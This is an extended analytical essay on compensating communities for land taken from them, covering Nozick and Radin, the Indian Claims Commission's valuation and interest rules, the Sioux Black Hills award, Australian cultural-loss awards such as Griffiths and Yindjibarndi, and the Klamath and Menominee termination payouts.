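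### Whether payment makes a taking legitimate

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why a society should not permit people to cross one another's boundaries whenever they pay full compensation. He used "boundary" to mean the limit of what others may do to a person or her property without her consent.

One of Nozick's answers is that full compensation brings the victim back to where she started, so the person who crossed the boundary gets all the gains from what is in effect a trade. Another is that people dread some things even if they know they will be paid for them. Those who are never attacked may feel this dread too, but nobody compensates them because nothing happened to them. Nozick also thought that such a system treated people as means to other people's ends.

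The argument about fear fits a protected community well. Under a liability rule, its members have to plan around a possible taking. They might put off building a school or see their children move away. A court that values the land on the date of a taking will not count these losses, and if no taking occurs, no court will hear about them.

Nozick saw a case for allowing uninvited crossings that people do not fear when reaching agreement beforehand would cost more than compensating them afterwards, though the unequal division of the gains still troubled him. A known community with a council and a fixed address will seldom meet those conditions. A greater difficulty in applying his argument to a community is that he was writing about individuals. A council with a veto can overrule members who would gladly sell, whose autonomy also matters.

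Coleman and Kraus discuss a related case from the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin, burns the furniture to keep warm and eats the food. He does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner compensation. A vandal who wrecks the cabin for fun also owes compensation. Payment can thus be a condition on which a person may use someone else's property, or it can repair the damage from an act that remains wrong even after he pays.

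The distinction matters when a law both requires consent and provides a right to compensation. If consent and payment are alternatives, a taker who pays has satisfied every claim the community had. If consent is the only legitimate way to acquire the land, and compensation is owed when someone takes it anyway, the taking remains illegitimate after payment and the community still has a grievance. American takings law treats payment as one of the terms of a lawful transfer, but the Sioux treaty of 1868, which requires signatures, reads more naturally the second way. A drafter should state which is meant, since a promise of compensation alone could mean either.

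### Land that money cannot replace

The figure of 160 in the example assumes that some amount of money would satisfy the community. Radin (1982) gives a reason to doubt this in *Property and Personhood*. Some possessions, such as a wedding ring or a house, are so closely tied to who a person is that losing them causes a pain no replacement can relieve. Radin thought the law should protect such things more strongly than property people hold only for its exchange value.

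If a community's land is of this kind, it has no true price for a court to find. The surplus can't be calculated either, because there is no price to subtract from the taker's 400.

Radin's test is hard to apply from outside. Any owner can say that nothing could replace her land, and one holding out for more money has a strong reason to say so. Schnably, in *Property and Pragmatism*, objects that Radin appeals to a consensus about such matters that does not exist. Extending the test from a person's ring to a people's territory also needs its own defence, since the members of a community may feel very differently about the same valley. A community's conduct is better evidence than its statements. The Sioux have left a very large award untouched for decades, which is hard to explain if they only wanted a better price, although refusing the money may also help preserve their claim to the land.

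### Putting the sale to a vote

Several proposals from the American debate around the *Kelo* decision try to keep the power to assemble land while giving residents some choice. *Land Assembly Districts* (Heller and Hills, 2008) proposes giving a neighbourhood a legal structure like that of a condominium, so that the neighbours could decide together whether to accept or veto a developer's project and would share in the gains. *Moving Past Kelo* (Nelson and Norcross) proposes similar bargaining associations, which would need a high supermajority, but not unanimity, both to form and to accept an offer.

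Such a vote gives the group a property rule against the developer, but it leaves each member with a protection closer to a liability rule, since the others can sell her home over her objection. It solves the problem of Guidacres and stops a buyer from buying out members one at a time. Whether it also stops wasteful sales depends on how attachment is spread among the voters.

Suppose the community in the example has 100 members. Sixty value their share of the land at 1 each and forty value theirs at 2.5 each, for a total of 160. A developer offers 130, or 1.3 for each member. The sixty would gain 0.3 each and vote yes, while the forty would lose 1.2 each and vote no. Under simple majority rule, the community sells and ends up 30 worse off, the loss that a veto was supposed to prevent. A three-quarters rule blocks this sale. But if eighty members value their shares at 1 and twenty at 4, the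 total is again 160 and the same offer passes with 80 percent of the vote. A higher threshold protects smaller minorities, but it also lets smaller groups hold out.

Heller and Hills designed their districts for land that is hard to assemble only because too many people own it. A tribe usually already has a body that decides for it, so the proposal would add only the veto. Even a veto is of little use if the project will go ahead regardless, as the Cheyenne River Sioux may well have expected when they voted on the Oahe land.

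### Letting the owner name the price

Fennell suggests that owners could volunteer to name their own price in advance, at least when a taking would benefit a private party and its public purpose is unclear. An owner who does this exercises her autonomy by agreeing beforehand to a sale on her own terms. Fennell doesn't claim that this puts a value on autonomy.

An owner could name an absurdly high price. To discourage this, Bell and Parchomovsky propose in *Taking Compensation Private* that the government either take the property at the owner's price or leave it alone. If the government leaves it alone, the owner may not sell during her lifetime for less than that price, adjusted for changes in local house prices, and her property tax is based on a discounted version of the price she named. They argue that under most conditions this would make owners report honestly.

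In the example, a community that honestly named 160 would keep its land when the taker valued it at 130. When the taker valued it at 400, the land would go for 160 and the taker would keep the whole surplus. The community therefore has a reason to name more than its true value, and the two penalties would do little to stop it. A limit on resale does not deter people who never intend to sell, and a community has no lifetime after which the limit ends. If the land is exempt from property tax, the second penalty disappears as well, and the community can name a price that nobody will ever pay, which amounts to a veto.

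Taxing the land on the price the community names would discourage it from overstating that price, but would create a worse problem. At a rate of 2 percent, ignoring the discount, a community that named 160 would pay 3.2 a year, compared with 2 on the market value of 100. It would pay the extra 1.2 every year because it is attached to its home, and a poor community might have to name a lower price because it could not afford the tax on its true price.

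In *Fee Simple Obsolete*, Fennell (2016) goes further and proposes a form of ownership that is open to repurchase from the start. She points out that ordinary ownership already works this way, because the government can end it through eminent domain. In her example, a distressed city such as Detroit sells fifty adjoining house lots to private buyers but reserves an option to buy them all back after ten or twenty years, at a price set by a fixed method. The city could sell this option to a developer, who would have to buy the entire block or nothing. The option would take effect only under conditions stated in advance, such as the block falling behind the surrounding region in property values or density.

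Buyers in Detroit would know these terms and could go elsewhere, so their consent would be real. But the conditions would be dangerous in a guarantee for a protected community. Such a community may be poorer or more thinly settled than its surroundings because it lives differently, and the option would open its land to purchase for that reason. Wyman's *In Defense of the Fee Simple* opposes the broader movement to let private parties force owners to sell, but grants that the movement's critique of perpetual ownership is significant.

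### What consent means where the law requires it

Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, prohibits states from forcibly removing indigenous peoples from their lands. Any relocation requires their free, prior and informed consent, an agreement on just and fair compensation and, where possible, an option to return. This is a property rule because a state cannot substitute compensation for consent. The option to return goes beyond what an ordinary seller gets.

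But Article 10 covers only relocation. If a government floods a people's pasture but leaves their houses standing, Article 32 applies. It requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, which many governments read as a duty to seek consent but not necessarily to obtain it. The Declaration also lacks the binding force of a treaty. Article 46 allows limits on the Declaration's rights if they are set by law and strictly necessary to protect the rights of others or to meet the most compelling requirements of a democratic society. A government that wanted to override a refusal would probably invoke this article first.

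The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), and its judgment did bind the state. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forest. Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions on their territory without properly consulting them. The court held that the state could restrict their property only if it consulted them, had the environmental and social effects assessed beforehand and gave them a reasonable share of the benefits. It derived this share from the right to just compensation, so in the earlier example the community could claim part of the 240 as well as its lost 60. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, the state also had to obtain the Saramaka's consent according to their customs.

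Below that threshold, the state may go ahead after consultation even if the people object, and the state is the first to judge how large a project is. A people who disagree may need years of litigation to prove the state wrong. The court also held that no restriction, whatever the project's size, may deny the Saramaka their survival as a tribal people. But the court has no police or treasury of its own and depends on Suriname to carry out the judgment.

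Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976 lets traditional Aboriginal owners veto mineral exploration on their land without first going to court. Land trusts hold the land for them and cannot sell it on the open market. A company that wants to explore there needs the consent of the local Land Council, a statutory body that represents Aboriginal people in the area. The council may consent only if the traditional owners understand the proposal and agree to it as a group. If they refuse, the company normally has to wait five years before it can ask again.

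The Governor-General can override a refusal by proclaiming that the national interest requires the licence. Since amendments in 1987, the owners have also had to use their veto at the exploration stage. If they let a company explore, they can negotiate the terms of a later mine but cannot refuse it. They therefore have to decide whether to allow a mine before anyone knows what is in the ground or what it is worth.

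The Act also prevents the Northern Territory's government, but not the federal parliament, from acquiring the land compulsorily. In 2007 that parliament gave the federal government five-year leases over dozens of Aboriginal communities without the owners' consent. Some of the owners challenged this, but the High Court of Australia rejected their case in *Wurridjal v Commonwealth* (2009), holding that the legislation provided "just terms", the Australian constitution's counterpart to just compensation. The traditional owners could refuse a mining company, but against the federal government they had only a right to be paid.

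## Check how the price is set

A community that cannot refuse a taking depends on how someone else calculates the price. For tribes in the United States, the Indian Claims Commission did most of these calculations between 1946 and 1978. It valued land at what a buyer at the time would have paid, then made deductions. More recently, Australian courts have tried to price a people's spiritual connection to a place, which the Commission left out.

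### How the Commission reached a figure

Congress expected the Indian Claims Commission to investigate old grievances, but it soon worked like a court, with the tribe's lawyers on one side and the Justice Department on the other. Tribes filed 370 petitions, which the Commission divided into 617 cases, or dockets. Most were about land that a tribe had given up by treaty for very little. The Commission could award only money. According to its final report, it usually heard a land claim in three stages: title, then value and liability, then offsets.

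At the title stage, the tribe had to show that it had held a definite territory. This was easy if a treaty had recognised its title. Otherwise, anthropologists and historians had to testify that the tribe had used the land exclusively and for a long time. Between 20 and 50 years seems to have been long enough, but exclusivity was harder to prove. Many peoples let others hunt or gather on their land, and evidence of shared use could defeat the claims of all of them. The Commission's map of the territories it recognised has gaps between neighbouring tribes, and Commissioner Richard Yarborough thought the exclusivity requirement had often caused them.

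The Commission then fixed the date on which the tribe lost the land, usually the date of the treaty, and heard appraisers from both sides on the land's market value on that date. It subtracted whatever the United States had paid. A tribe that had signed a treaty often had to show that the price was "unconscionable" rather than merely low, which the Court of Claims described in 1956 as a disparity that "shocks the conscience". In a later case, the court agreed with the Commission that a payment of less than half the land's value met this test.

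Applied strictly, a rule like this produces strange results. If the land was worth $1 million, a tribe that had received $490,000 could recover the other $510,000, but a tribe that had received $510,000 would get nothing more. The judges seem to have disliked this too. When the Commission rejected a claim because the tribe had received more than half the value, the Court of Claims consistently reversed it, finding that the land had been worth more or the payment had been smaller.

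"Gratuitous offsets" came next. These were sums the government had voluntarily spent on the tribe after the claim arose. The government could ask the Commission to deduct this spending from the award if it had benefited the tribe as a whole. The 1946 Act ruled out about a quarter of the more than 50 categories of spending that the government had previously deducted. The remaining deductions are hard to defend, because they let the government treat a past gift as an advance payment for land it had bought too cheaply. The Commission allowed fewer of them over time. When the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes brought a case, the government asked for about $2 million in offsets. The Commission allowed $400,000 in 1957, then none on rehearing.

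The tribe also had to pay its lawyers, who could receive up to 10 percent of the award plus expenses. Expert witnesses were expensive too. The Justice Department spent $2.5 million on its own experts between 1954 and 1962, and many tribes could not afford to match that. In 1963 Congress created a $900,000 fund from which tribes could borrow to hire experts, and the tribes repaid the loans, with interest, out of their awards.

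The table follows an invented claim through these steps, leaving out expenses and loans.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value of the land at the treaty date | $1,000,000 |
| Price paid under the treaty | −$300,000 |
| Offsets | −$50,000 |
| Award | $650,000 |
| Lawyers' fee at the 10 percent maximum | −$65,000 |
| Left for the tribe | $585,000 |

If the treaty dated from 1855 and the award from 1965, the tribe would receive $585,000, with no compensation for the 110 years it had gone without either the land or the money.

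### Why most awards carried no interest

A tribe could receive interest only for a constitutional taking, and signing a treaty for a terrible price did not count as one. The Commission refused interest in one of its first cases, brought by the Loyal Creek Indians, and the Court of Claims agreed. A case involving the Osage Nation extended the refusal to claims about unconscionable prices and dishonourable dealings, the two grounds that Congress had added specifically to help tribes.

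The Indian Claims Commission acknowledged that the main reason for these precedents was "judicial fiscal responsibility". When a group of Oregon tribes asked the Supreme Court for interest, the Solicitor General warned that paying interest on every old claim could cost billions of dollars. The interest in that case came to $15 million on land worth $3 million.

This is a reason for a government to worry about its budget, but it has nothing to do with what the tribes had lost. It also rewards delay, since the longer the government waits to pay, the more interest it owes and the stronger the argument for paying none. In the invented claim, simple interest at 5 percent would have added $3,575,000 to the award of $650,000. Denying interest would have cost the tribe far more than the offsets and the lawyers' fee combined.

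### The Black Hills award

The Sioux claim went through the same steps, but it ended as a constitutional taking dated 28 February 1877. The Commission valued the land and some rights of way at $17,103,484 and added $450,000 for gold that miners had removed before the Act.

The government had spent far more than this sum on rations, so offsets could have wiped it out. In 1974 Congress amended the 1946 Act so that the government could no longer deduct food and rations from an award. The U.S. Court of Claims deducted nothing in its 1979 order.

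The 5 percent interest applied to the $17,103,484 but not to the $450,000, because the court had decided that the miners' removal of the gold was not a taking by the government. The tribes would therefore receive the same $450,000 however long they waited.

The order does not specify whether the interest was simple or compound. Simple interest adds the same amount every year, while compound interest also accrues on the interest already owed. The next table shows both, calculated from the figures in the order up to the Supreme Court's decision on 30 June 1980.

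| Part of the award | 1877 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Land, 5 percent simple interest | $17.1 million | $105.5 million |
| Land, 5 percent compounded yearly | $17.1 million | about $2.6 billion |
| Gold, no interest | $450,000 | $450,000 |

The Supreme Court described the award as over $100 million, so the interest must have been simple. A 10 percent fee on the total of about $105.9 million would allow the lawyers up to $10.6 million.

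Compounding the interest would have made the award about 25 times larger, a much bigger difference than the appraisers were likely to produce by arguing about the land's value. Simple interest at 5 percent over this period brings the same return as about 1.8 percent compounded. It also gave the government less and less financial reason to hurry, because a year's delay added 5 percent to the debt in the first year but only 0.8 percent by 1980.

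The Sioux should not necessarily have received $2.6 billion, because that figure assumes they would have invested the whole price in 1877, when many of them were short of food, and spent none of the income for a century. But they would have benefited somewhat from spending money on cattle or food, and simple interest does not capture this well either. A guarantee of market value should state the rate of interest and whether it compounds, because over a long dispute these terms can matter more than the valuation.

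### What the tribes gained from the Commission

By the time it closed, the Commission had completed 546 dockets. It dismissed 204 and made 274 awards in the other 342, sometimes combining several dockets into one award. The awards totaled $818,172,606.64, an average of nearly $3 million, although about $121 million of the total was still open to appeal. Congress sent the unfinished cases to the Court of Claims.

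This was an improvement for the tribes. Before 1946 they had filed almost 200 claims in the Court of Claims and won awards in only 29, and the court dismissed most of the others on technicalities. About 63 percent of the dockets the Commission completed ended in an award. Tribes no longer needed a special Act of Congress to sue. They could also recover money for land held under aboriginal title, as the Court of Claims confirmed for the Otoe and Missouria Tribe in 1955, the year of the Tee-Hit-Ton decision.

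Even so, the sums were small for the amount of land. The tribes had ceded nearly two billion acres in 370 treaties, so the awards come to about 41 cents an acre, although the claims did not cover all of that land. Federal officials estimated that the United States had originally paid about $800 million for most of its public land. The Commission's awards therefore roughly doubled the purchase price, but they were paid in dollars that bought much less than those of a century earlier.

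Derocher (2022), in *Manifesting a Better Destiny*, argues that the Commission could not achieve its aims because of Congress's reasons for creating it. He draws on the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who held that a marginalised group makes progress when its interests align with those of the people in power. In Derocher's account, Congress wanted to reward the service of Native soldiers in the Second World War and to make the United States look better to countries emerging from colonial rule. These motives were enough for Congress to create a claims tribunal, but they limited how much it could put right.

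Some direct evidence for this comes from Interior Secretary Julius Krug, who recommended the bill partly because it would "strengthen our moral position in the eyes of many other minority peoples". Derocher also criticises the Commission for failing to investigate. Congress had given it an investigation division to check claims independently, but the Commission, by its own account, hardly ever used this power. A tribe's case therefore depended on what its own lawyers and experts could find.

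Officials took a more favorable view. The Indian Claims Commission wrote that it had succeeded in "mitigating many of the problems" that westward settlement had caused, and the Court of Claims called the 1946 Act a remedy for long-standing wrongs. The Commission was not a neutral judge of its own work, but the rise in successful claims supports a weaker version of this view.

Congress also wanted the claims to end. Representative Henry Jackson, who chaired the House committee on Indian affairs, complained in 1945 that Congress was "being harassed constantly" by bills about them. Once a tribe received an award, it could never bring another claim over the same matter. In 1961 a Senate committee wrote that Indians would probably resist termination, the ending of a tribe's relationship with the United States, until the government had settled their claims. Some legislators therefore expected the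 payments to make termination easier. A community that accepts a settlement should ask which matters the other side believes it resolves.

### Adding a percentage to market value

The Commission's figures, like market value generally, included nothing for a tribe's attachment to its land. After the *Kelo* decision, a few states began paying some owners more than market value. Michigan pays at least 125 percent of market value for a person's main home. Missouri pays 125 percent for a home and 150 percent for property that has been in the same family for at least 50 years. Missouri calls the extra 50 percent "heritage value".

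In the earlier example, land with a market value of 100 was worth 160 to its community. Even Missouri's higher rate would pay the community only 150, which is 10 less than the land was worth to it. But that rate would prevent the wasteful taking, because a taker who valued the land at 130 would not pay 150 for it.

A fixed percentage bonus is easy to calculate, and owners do not have to prove how much they will miss the place. But the bonus depends on the market price, so a family with an expensive house gets far more for its attachment than a people with a deep connection to cheap land. Reservation land is often remote and hard to sell, so a percentage would help least where the gap between market value and the community's own valuation may be widest.

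### A separate price for cultural loss

Australian courts have gone further by valuing a people's connection to its land separately from the land itself. They do this for native title, the rights in land that Australian law recognises because they come from a people's own laws and customs. Exclusive native title lets its holders keep others out, while non-exclusive title lets them use the land, for example to hunt or hold ceremonies, but not control who enters.

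The leading case is Northern Territory v. Griffiths, which the High Court of Australia decided in 2019. The Northern Territory had granted land and built public works in and around the small town of Timber Creek, and this affected the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples over 1.27 square kilometres. The court awarded them about A$2.53 million, which had three parts:

- A$320,250 for economic loss. This was half the freehold value, the price of ordinary full ownership, because their rights were non-exclusive.
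- A$910,100 in simple interest on the economic loss.
- A$1.3 million for cultural loss.

The court valued economic loss by adapting the usual question of what a willing buyer would have paid. It valued cultural loss by asking what sum Australian society would regard as appropriate for the damage to the people's attachment to the land and their ability to gain spiritual sustenance from it. The Native Title Act normally limits compensation to the freehold value of the land, but the High Court applied that limit only to economic loss, as White & Case's *Australian Federal Court makes landmark decision on compensation entitlements for native title* explains. A court can therefore award far more for a people's connection to a place than the place would sell for.

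In Commonwealth v. Yunupingu (2025), the High Court widened the group of people who can claim compensation. The case concerned land in Arnhem Land where the federal government had allowed bauxite mining before the Northern Territory became self-governing. The court held that the constitutional promise of "just terms" applied there, and that a government could owe compensation for extinguishing native title. Native title in Australia now has protection that the Tee-Hit-Ton could not get for aboriginal title in the United States. The court did not set a price.

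### The price of the Yindjibarndi's loss

The largest cultural-loss award so far went to the Yindjibarndi people of the Pilbara, a mining region in Western Australia. They claimed native title over their land in 2003, and a court recognised it in 2017, with exclusive rights over part of the land. While the claim was pending, the state granted mining rights there to companies in the Fortescue group. In 2012, Fortescue opened the Solomon Hub, a large complex of iron ore mines, without the Yindjibarndi's agreement.

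The Yindjibarndi's corporation asked for more than A$1.8 billion. The Federal Court of Australia's *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026) shows that the two sides proposed very different amounts. The last row of the table shows the final orders, as reported in National Indigenous Times' *Federal Court issues orders in landmark native title compensation case*. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

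| | Economic loss | Cultural loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yindjibarndi corporation | more than $800 million | $1 billion |
| Western Australia | $128,114 | $5 million to $10 million |
| Fortescue | at most $95,197 | at most $8 million |
| Court | $136,757, plus $217,152 interest | $150 million |

The corporation argued that miners in the Pilbara typically pay traditional owners a royalty of about 0.5 percent, and it based its economic claim on what Fortescue would have had to pay for consent over the life of the mines. Justice Stephen Burley rejected the claim because he read the Act as compensating people for the effect on their rights in the land, which he measured by freehold value. He added that the corporation's expert evidence would not have proved its figure anyway.

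Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal $150 Million Federal Court Native Title* summarises the calculation. The judge started with the full freehold value where the Yindjibarndi had exclusive rights and half of it where they did not. He then reduced the sum because the mining rights were temporary, many of them overlapped, and some affected the land less than others. The land was worth little because it was mostly suitable for grazing. The result was about $243 per square kilometre over the whole claim area. An extra 50 percent, as in Missouri, would have added about $68,000.

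This time the judge awarded compound interest, accepting that the Yindjibarndi would have invested the money if they had received it when the state granted the mining rights. A similar finding might have benefited the Sioux enormously, but here it applied only to the small economic award.

To assess cultural loss, the court heard some of the evidence on Yindjibarndi land. One witness, Middleton Cheedy, described waiting at a railway crossing while trains up to 2.4 kilometres long carried his country away to the ports. Fortescue's records listed 240 heritage sites from which the company had removed artefacts, and the mines had completely destroyed 124 of those sites. In the full judgment, which has the same title, Burley (2026) compared the mines to "a vast hole in the canvas" of a painting. He assessed the harm to the country as a whole because the Yindjibarndi do not regard it as a collection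 of separate sites.

He also looked at earlier awards, including one that another Federal Court judge had made a few months earlier for the McArthur River mine in the Northern Territory. The figures in the last column below come from simple division.

| Case | Area affected | Rights | Cultural-loss award | Per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths | 1.27 km² | Non-exclusive | A$1.3 million | A$1.02 million |
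| McArthur River | 130.7 km² | Non-exclusive | A$60 million | A$0.46 million |
| Yindjibarndi, whole claim | 563 km² | Partly exclusive | A$150 million | A$0.27 million |
| Yindjibarndi, mines only | 135.48 km² | About 70 percent exclusive | A$150 million | A$1.11 million |

The McArthur River figure is the amount before A$6 million was deducted for the claimants' agreement with the mine's owner. At the Griffiths rate, the award for the whole Yindjibarndi area would have been about $576 million. Burley thought this excessive and used such comparisons only as a rough check. He increased the award because the land had been almost untouched before the mines and because many of the Yindjibarndi's rights were exclusive. He reduced it significantly for land outside the mines because the damage there was lighter and the Yindjibarndi would probably get that land back sooner. He then settled on $150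 million without putting a figure on any particular loss.

It is hard to say whether this is the right amount, and another careful judge might have awarded half or twice as much. Still, a rough estimate of the main loss seems better than measuring a minor loss exactly. Appraisers can check market value against other sales, but that kind of precision can lead to results like the court's economic figure for the rights at stake, which was less than the price of a house.

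The amount may still change on appeal. Western Australia appealed to clarify the law for future negotiations, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026), and the Yindjibarndi voted unanimously to appeal for a larger sum. McNamara's *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling* (2026) reports that Fortescue had also appealed by 21 September 2026. The company had already paid the award, and it said it had sought an agreement with the Yindjibarndi for 15 years, according to SteelOrbis' *Yindjibarndi group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue's Solomon iron ore operations*.

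### Whether paying for cultural loss restores autonomy

The Yindjibarndi award comes closer to paying for lost self-government than anything the Indian Claims Commission did. The judge, Burley, counted the loss of the "right and duty to be asked" when strangers come onto the land. This is close to the first part of the test for autonomy, land under the community's own rules. Burley also counted the Yindjibarndi's inability to look after the country and their feeling of powerlessness.

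But the Yindjibarndi did not get the right back, and they still cannot enter the mining area without permission. Their native title still exists there in law and will take effect again when the mining rights end, but Burley found that the mines had suppressed it completely, possibly until 2100. He thought some of the damage would be permanent, so he reduced the award only very slightly for the eventual return of the land.

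The award does not let the Yindjibarndi refuse another mine either. Australian law gives native title holders a right to negotiate over such projects, but not a veto. The corporation sought compensation for the commercial benefits it could have negotiated, but Burley held that the right to negotiate was not itself a native title right and that its loss was not compensable. The compensation covers the hurt of not being asked, as part of cultural loss, but its economic component excludes the price the Yindjibarndi might have obtained if Fortescue had needed their consent.

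A large award can still help a community that has no veto, because it raises what a company expects to pay if it goes ahead without an agreement. Fortescue had argued for a total of about $8 million, and companies that expected awards of that size would have little reason to offer more. An award of $150 million gives them a much stronger reason to negotiate, but it may not be enough. On the corporation's own figures, an agreement would have cost Fortescue more than $800 million in royalties over several decades. The judge found those figures unproven, but if a negotiated price would really be that high, a company would still do better to build first and pay the court's price later.

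The effect on future takings is less clear. In Griffiths, the High Court suggested that a people might feel less connected to land that earlier development had already damaged, and that compensation for cultural loss would then be lower. Each taking could therefore make the next one cheaper. But the comparison with a painting suggests that every new hole damages what remains of the picture, which would support a higher award. A guarantee should explicitly rule out a discount for earlier damage.

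Continuing membership depends partly on teaching young people what it means to belong. The Yindjibarndi told the court that they could no longer take their children to places where they would have taught them stories and ceremonies. Burley accepted that their ability to do this had been damaged and included that loss in the award. Money could pay for teaching elsewhere, and Fortescue pointed out that people could still perform some cultural activities away from the land. Dr Palmer, an anthropologist who gave evidence, thought that losing part of the country damaged the knowledge as a whole. The award might help the Yindjibarndi keep a strong community, but it cannot replace lessons tied to a particular cave or hill.

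The money may most help the body that decides on the community's behalf. Fortescue had to pay the Yindjibarndi's corporation, which could use the award to hire lawyers, run services or negotiate with the next company. But the award did not cover the loss this body suffered when the community split over whether to make an agreement with Fortescue and a group called Wirlu-Murra opposed the corporation's position. The corporation blamed Fortescue for the division and asked for compensation. Burley accepted that the division might have impaired the Yindjibarndi's rights, but found that the corporation had not proved that Fortescue's conduct caused it. He also held that the negotiations were not part of the government acts for which the Native Title Act provides compensation.

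## Check who is paid, and whether members can be bought out one at a time

Fortescue paid compensation to a single corporation that acts for the Yindjibarndi. A court or legislature can instead divide an award and pay each member separately, which is often what members want. But a common fund can support a council and its lawyers for decades, while a member who receives her own share can take it and leave. A buyer can also bypass the council and make each household a separate offer, and sometimes every household accepts and leaves, even though none of them wanted to go.

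### A common fund or separate payments

Suppose a tribe of 2,000 people wins $10 million. If it invests the money at 4 percent, it has $400,000 a year for teachers or a small legal office as long as it leaves the principal alone. If it divides the money equally, each member gets $5,000 once. A poor family may need the $5,000 more than a legal office, and it probably knows this better than the council does. But once the money is divided, the tribe has none of it left to fight the next taking, and members born the following year get no share.

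Separate payments also affect who may belong. Each person added to the membership roll reduces the others' shares, so existing members have a reason to keep newcomers off it.

How well a common fund serves a community depends on who manages it, and in the United States that is often the federal government. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government has held treaty payments in trust since 1820, and describes repeated concerns about mismanagement during the twentieth century. Since 1994 tribes have been able to submit plans to manage their trust funds themselves. The government may also hold money paid to individuals. About 411,000 individual accounts hold another $1.6 billion, some of it from judgments. In 2026 their owners still could not see their accounts online, so they had to telephone or contact field staff.

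### How the United States distributes an award

After a tribe wins a judgment, Congress has to appropriate the money, and then someone has to decide how to use it. The U.S. Code's *Plan for use or distribution of funds* contains the main rules, which date from 1973. Within a year of the appropriation, the Secretary of the Interior must send Congress a plan that identifies the present-day beneficiaries and proposes what to do with the money.

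The Secretary must first consider any plan the tribe suggests and hold a public hearing near where its members live. He must also find out what any minority among the beneficiaries wants, and tell Congress how far the plan reflects the tribe's wishes. If the plan divides an award between two or more tribes, he must get the consent of their governments or propose legislation instead. These sections do not require consent when only one tribe is involved, so its government can advise on how the award is used but might not make the final decision.

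At least 20 percent of the money must go to common needs such as education, unless the Secretary finds that the tribe's circumstances clearly justify an exception. In the example, the tribe would keep at least $2 million and each member could receive up to $4,000. Under the U.S. Congress' *Indian Tribal Judgment Funds Use or Distribution Act* (1973), money left over after the Secretary carries out a plan generally stays in trust for the tribe.

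The share of an award paid to individual members varies a good deal. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Winnebago Judgment Fund Plan Being Published* (1975) describes an award of $4.6 million for land that the Winnebago ceded between 1829 and 1837. The plan divided the money between a tribe in Nebraska and one in Wisconsin, and the Wisconsin tribe's entire share went to individual members. A law for three Sioux groups paid 70 percent to individuals (OpenJurist), but a later Sioux law, from 1998, prohibits such payments altogether (U.S. Code, *Use of distributed funds*). Neither law concerns the Black Hills award, whose distribution is disputed.

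### The Klamath termination

The Klamath Reservation in southern Oregon belonged to the Klamath and Modoc tribes and the Yahooskin Band of the Snake Indians. The federal government sold timber from the reservation's extremely valuable pine forest cheaply, but the Oregon History Project reports that the payments still made the Klamath rich compared with other American Indians.

On 13 August 1954 Congress passed an Act to end its trust responsibility for the reservation. Every adult had to either withdraw from the tribe and take their share of its assets in cash, or remain a member and leave their share in a jointly owned property under a management plan. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (1958) explained that adults would also choose for their minor children. Keeping the reservation as it was, with federal protection, was not an option. A Stanford study found in 1956 that the tribe was not ready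 for termination, but the election went ahead in 1958.

Most of the members withdrew. The Oregon Encyclopedia's *Termination and Restoration* gives their number as 1,659, or 78 percent of the 2,133 people on the final roll. The State of Oregon gives 1,440, but it also reports that 473 members remained, which is almost exactly how many would be left if 1,659 had withdrawn.

In 1961 those who withdrew received about $43,000 each, or about $71 million in total. The Oregon Encyclopedia's figure of $44,000 seems to be an estimate from before the payment. Early in 1958 the Interior Department had announced an appraisal of $121,659,618 for the tribe's property, including a forest of 694,000 acres. A later appraisal valued the lands at almost $91 million. An equal share would have been about $57,000 under the first appraisal and $42,700 under the second, so the payments appear to be based on the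 second.

Paying Klamath members to leave meant selling most of their forest. The Interior Department proposed a bill to ensure that buyers would keep managing the forest for a sustained yield of timber and that the Klamath would get fair market value. Congress let the federal government spend up to $90 million on forest land, according to the U.S. Code. One paper company bought about 90,000 acres, but most of the forest became the Winema National Forest. The Oregon Encyclopedia concludes that opportunists, especially the forest industry, benefited much more than the Klamath did.

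The members who remained kept about 145,000 acres, with a Portland bank as their trustee. The trust lasted little more than a decade. The State of Oregon says the members dissolved it in 1971, while the Oregon History Project says the bank gave it up in 1973. In August 1973 Congress authorised the government to take their forest by condemnation, the legal procedure for eminent domain, and add it to the Winema National Forest. People who had turned down a buyout in 1958 faced a compensated taking fifteen years later.

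The amount they received is less certain. The State of Oregon reports $273,000 each, which would total $129 million for 473 people. But according to the U.S. Code (2009), Congress had authorised no more than $70 million for the forest, which would have been about $148,000 each. Oregon's figure may include other assets or later payments, or it may be wrong.

Edison Chiloquin, a Klamath man, refused the settlement because he wanted 580 acres where his grandfather's village had stood. In 1980 President Carter granted him rights to the family's land, provided he used it only for traditional cultural purposes, as the Oregon History Project's *Winema National Forest* recounts.

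Congress restored federal recognition of the Klamath Tribes on 27 August 1986. The U.S. Code restores the rights and privileges that the tribe and its members lost through the 1954 Act, along with access to federal services. The Klamath regained a recognised government, but most of their land remained in the national forests, although Congress could have returned it because the United States owned those forests.

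In the 1958 election, 78 percent of the Klamath chose cash over a share in a forest under a management plan. Congress had already decided to end its protection of the reservation, so the result doesn't show that they wanted to dissolve their tribe. Some may have wanted the money under any conditions, but we can't tell how many from the election, because nobody asked the members whether they wanted termination and a buyout at all.

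### The Menominee payment

The Menominee of Wisconsin had won several claims against the United States before Congress terminated the tribe. The U.S. Court of Claims' *Menominee Tribe of Indians v. United States* records one judgment of $896,208.76 in January 1951. The tribe's money was in the U.S. Treasury, so members needed the government's permission to distribute it.

In June 1954 a single Act approved the payment and set up a program to end federal supervision of the Menominee tribe. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Menominee Per Capita Payment Proceeding Smoothly* (1954) reports that each member would receive $1,500 immediately and supervision would end before the end of 1958. The payments came first from a general tribal fund and then from the judgment fund, according to the U.S. Code's *Per capita payments to tribal members*.

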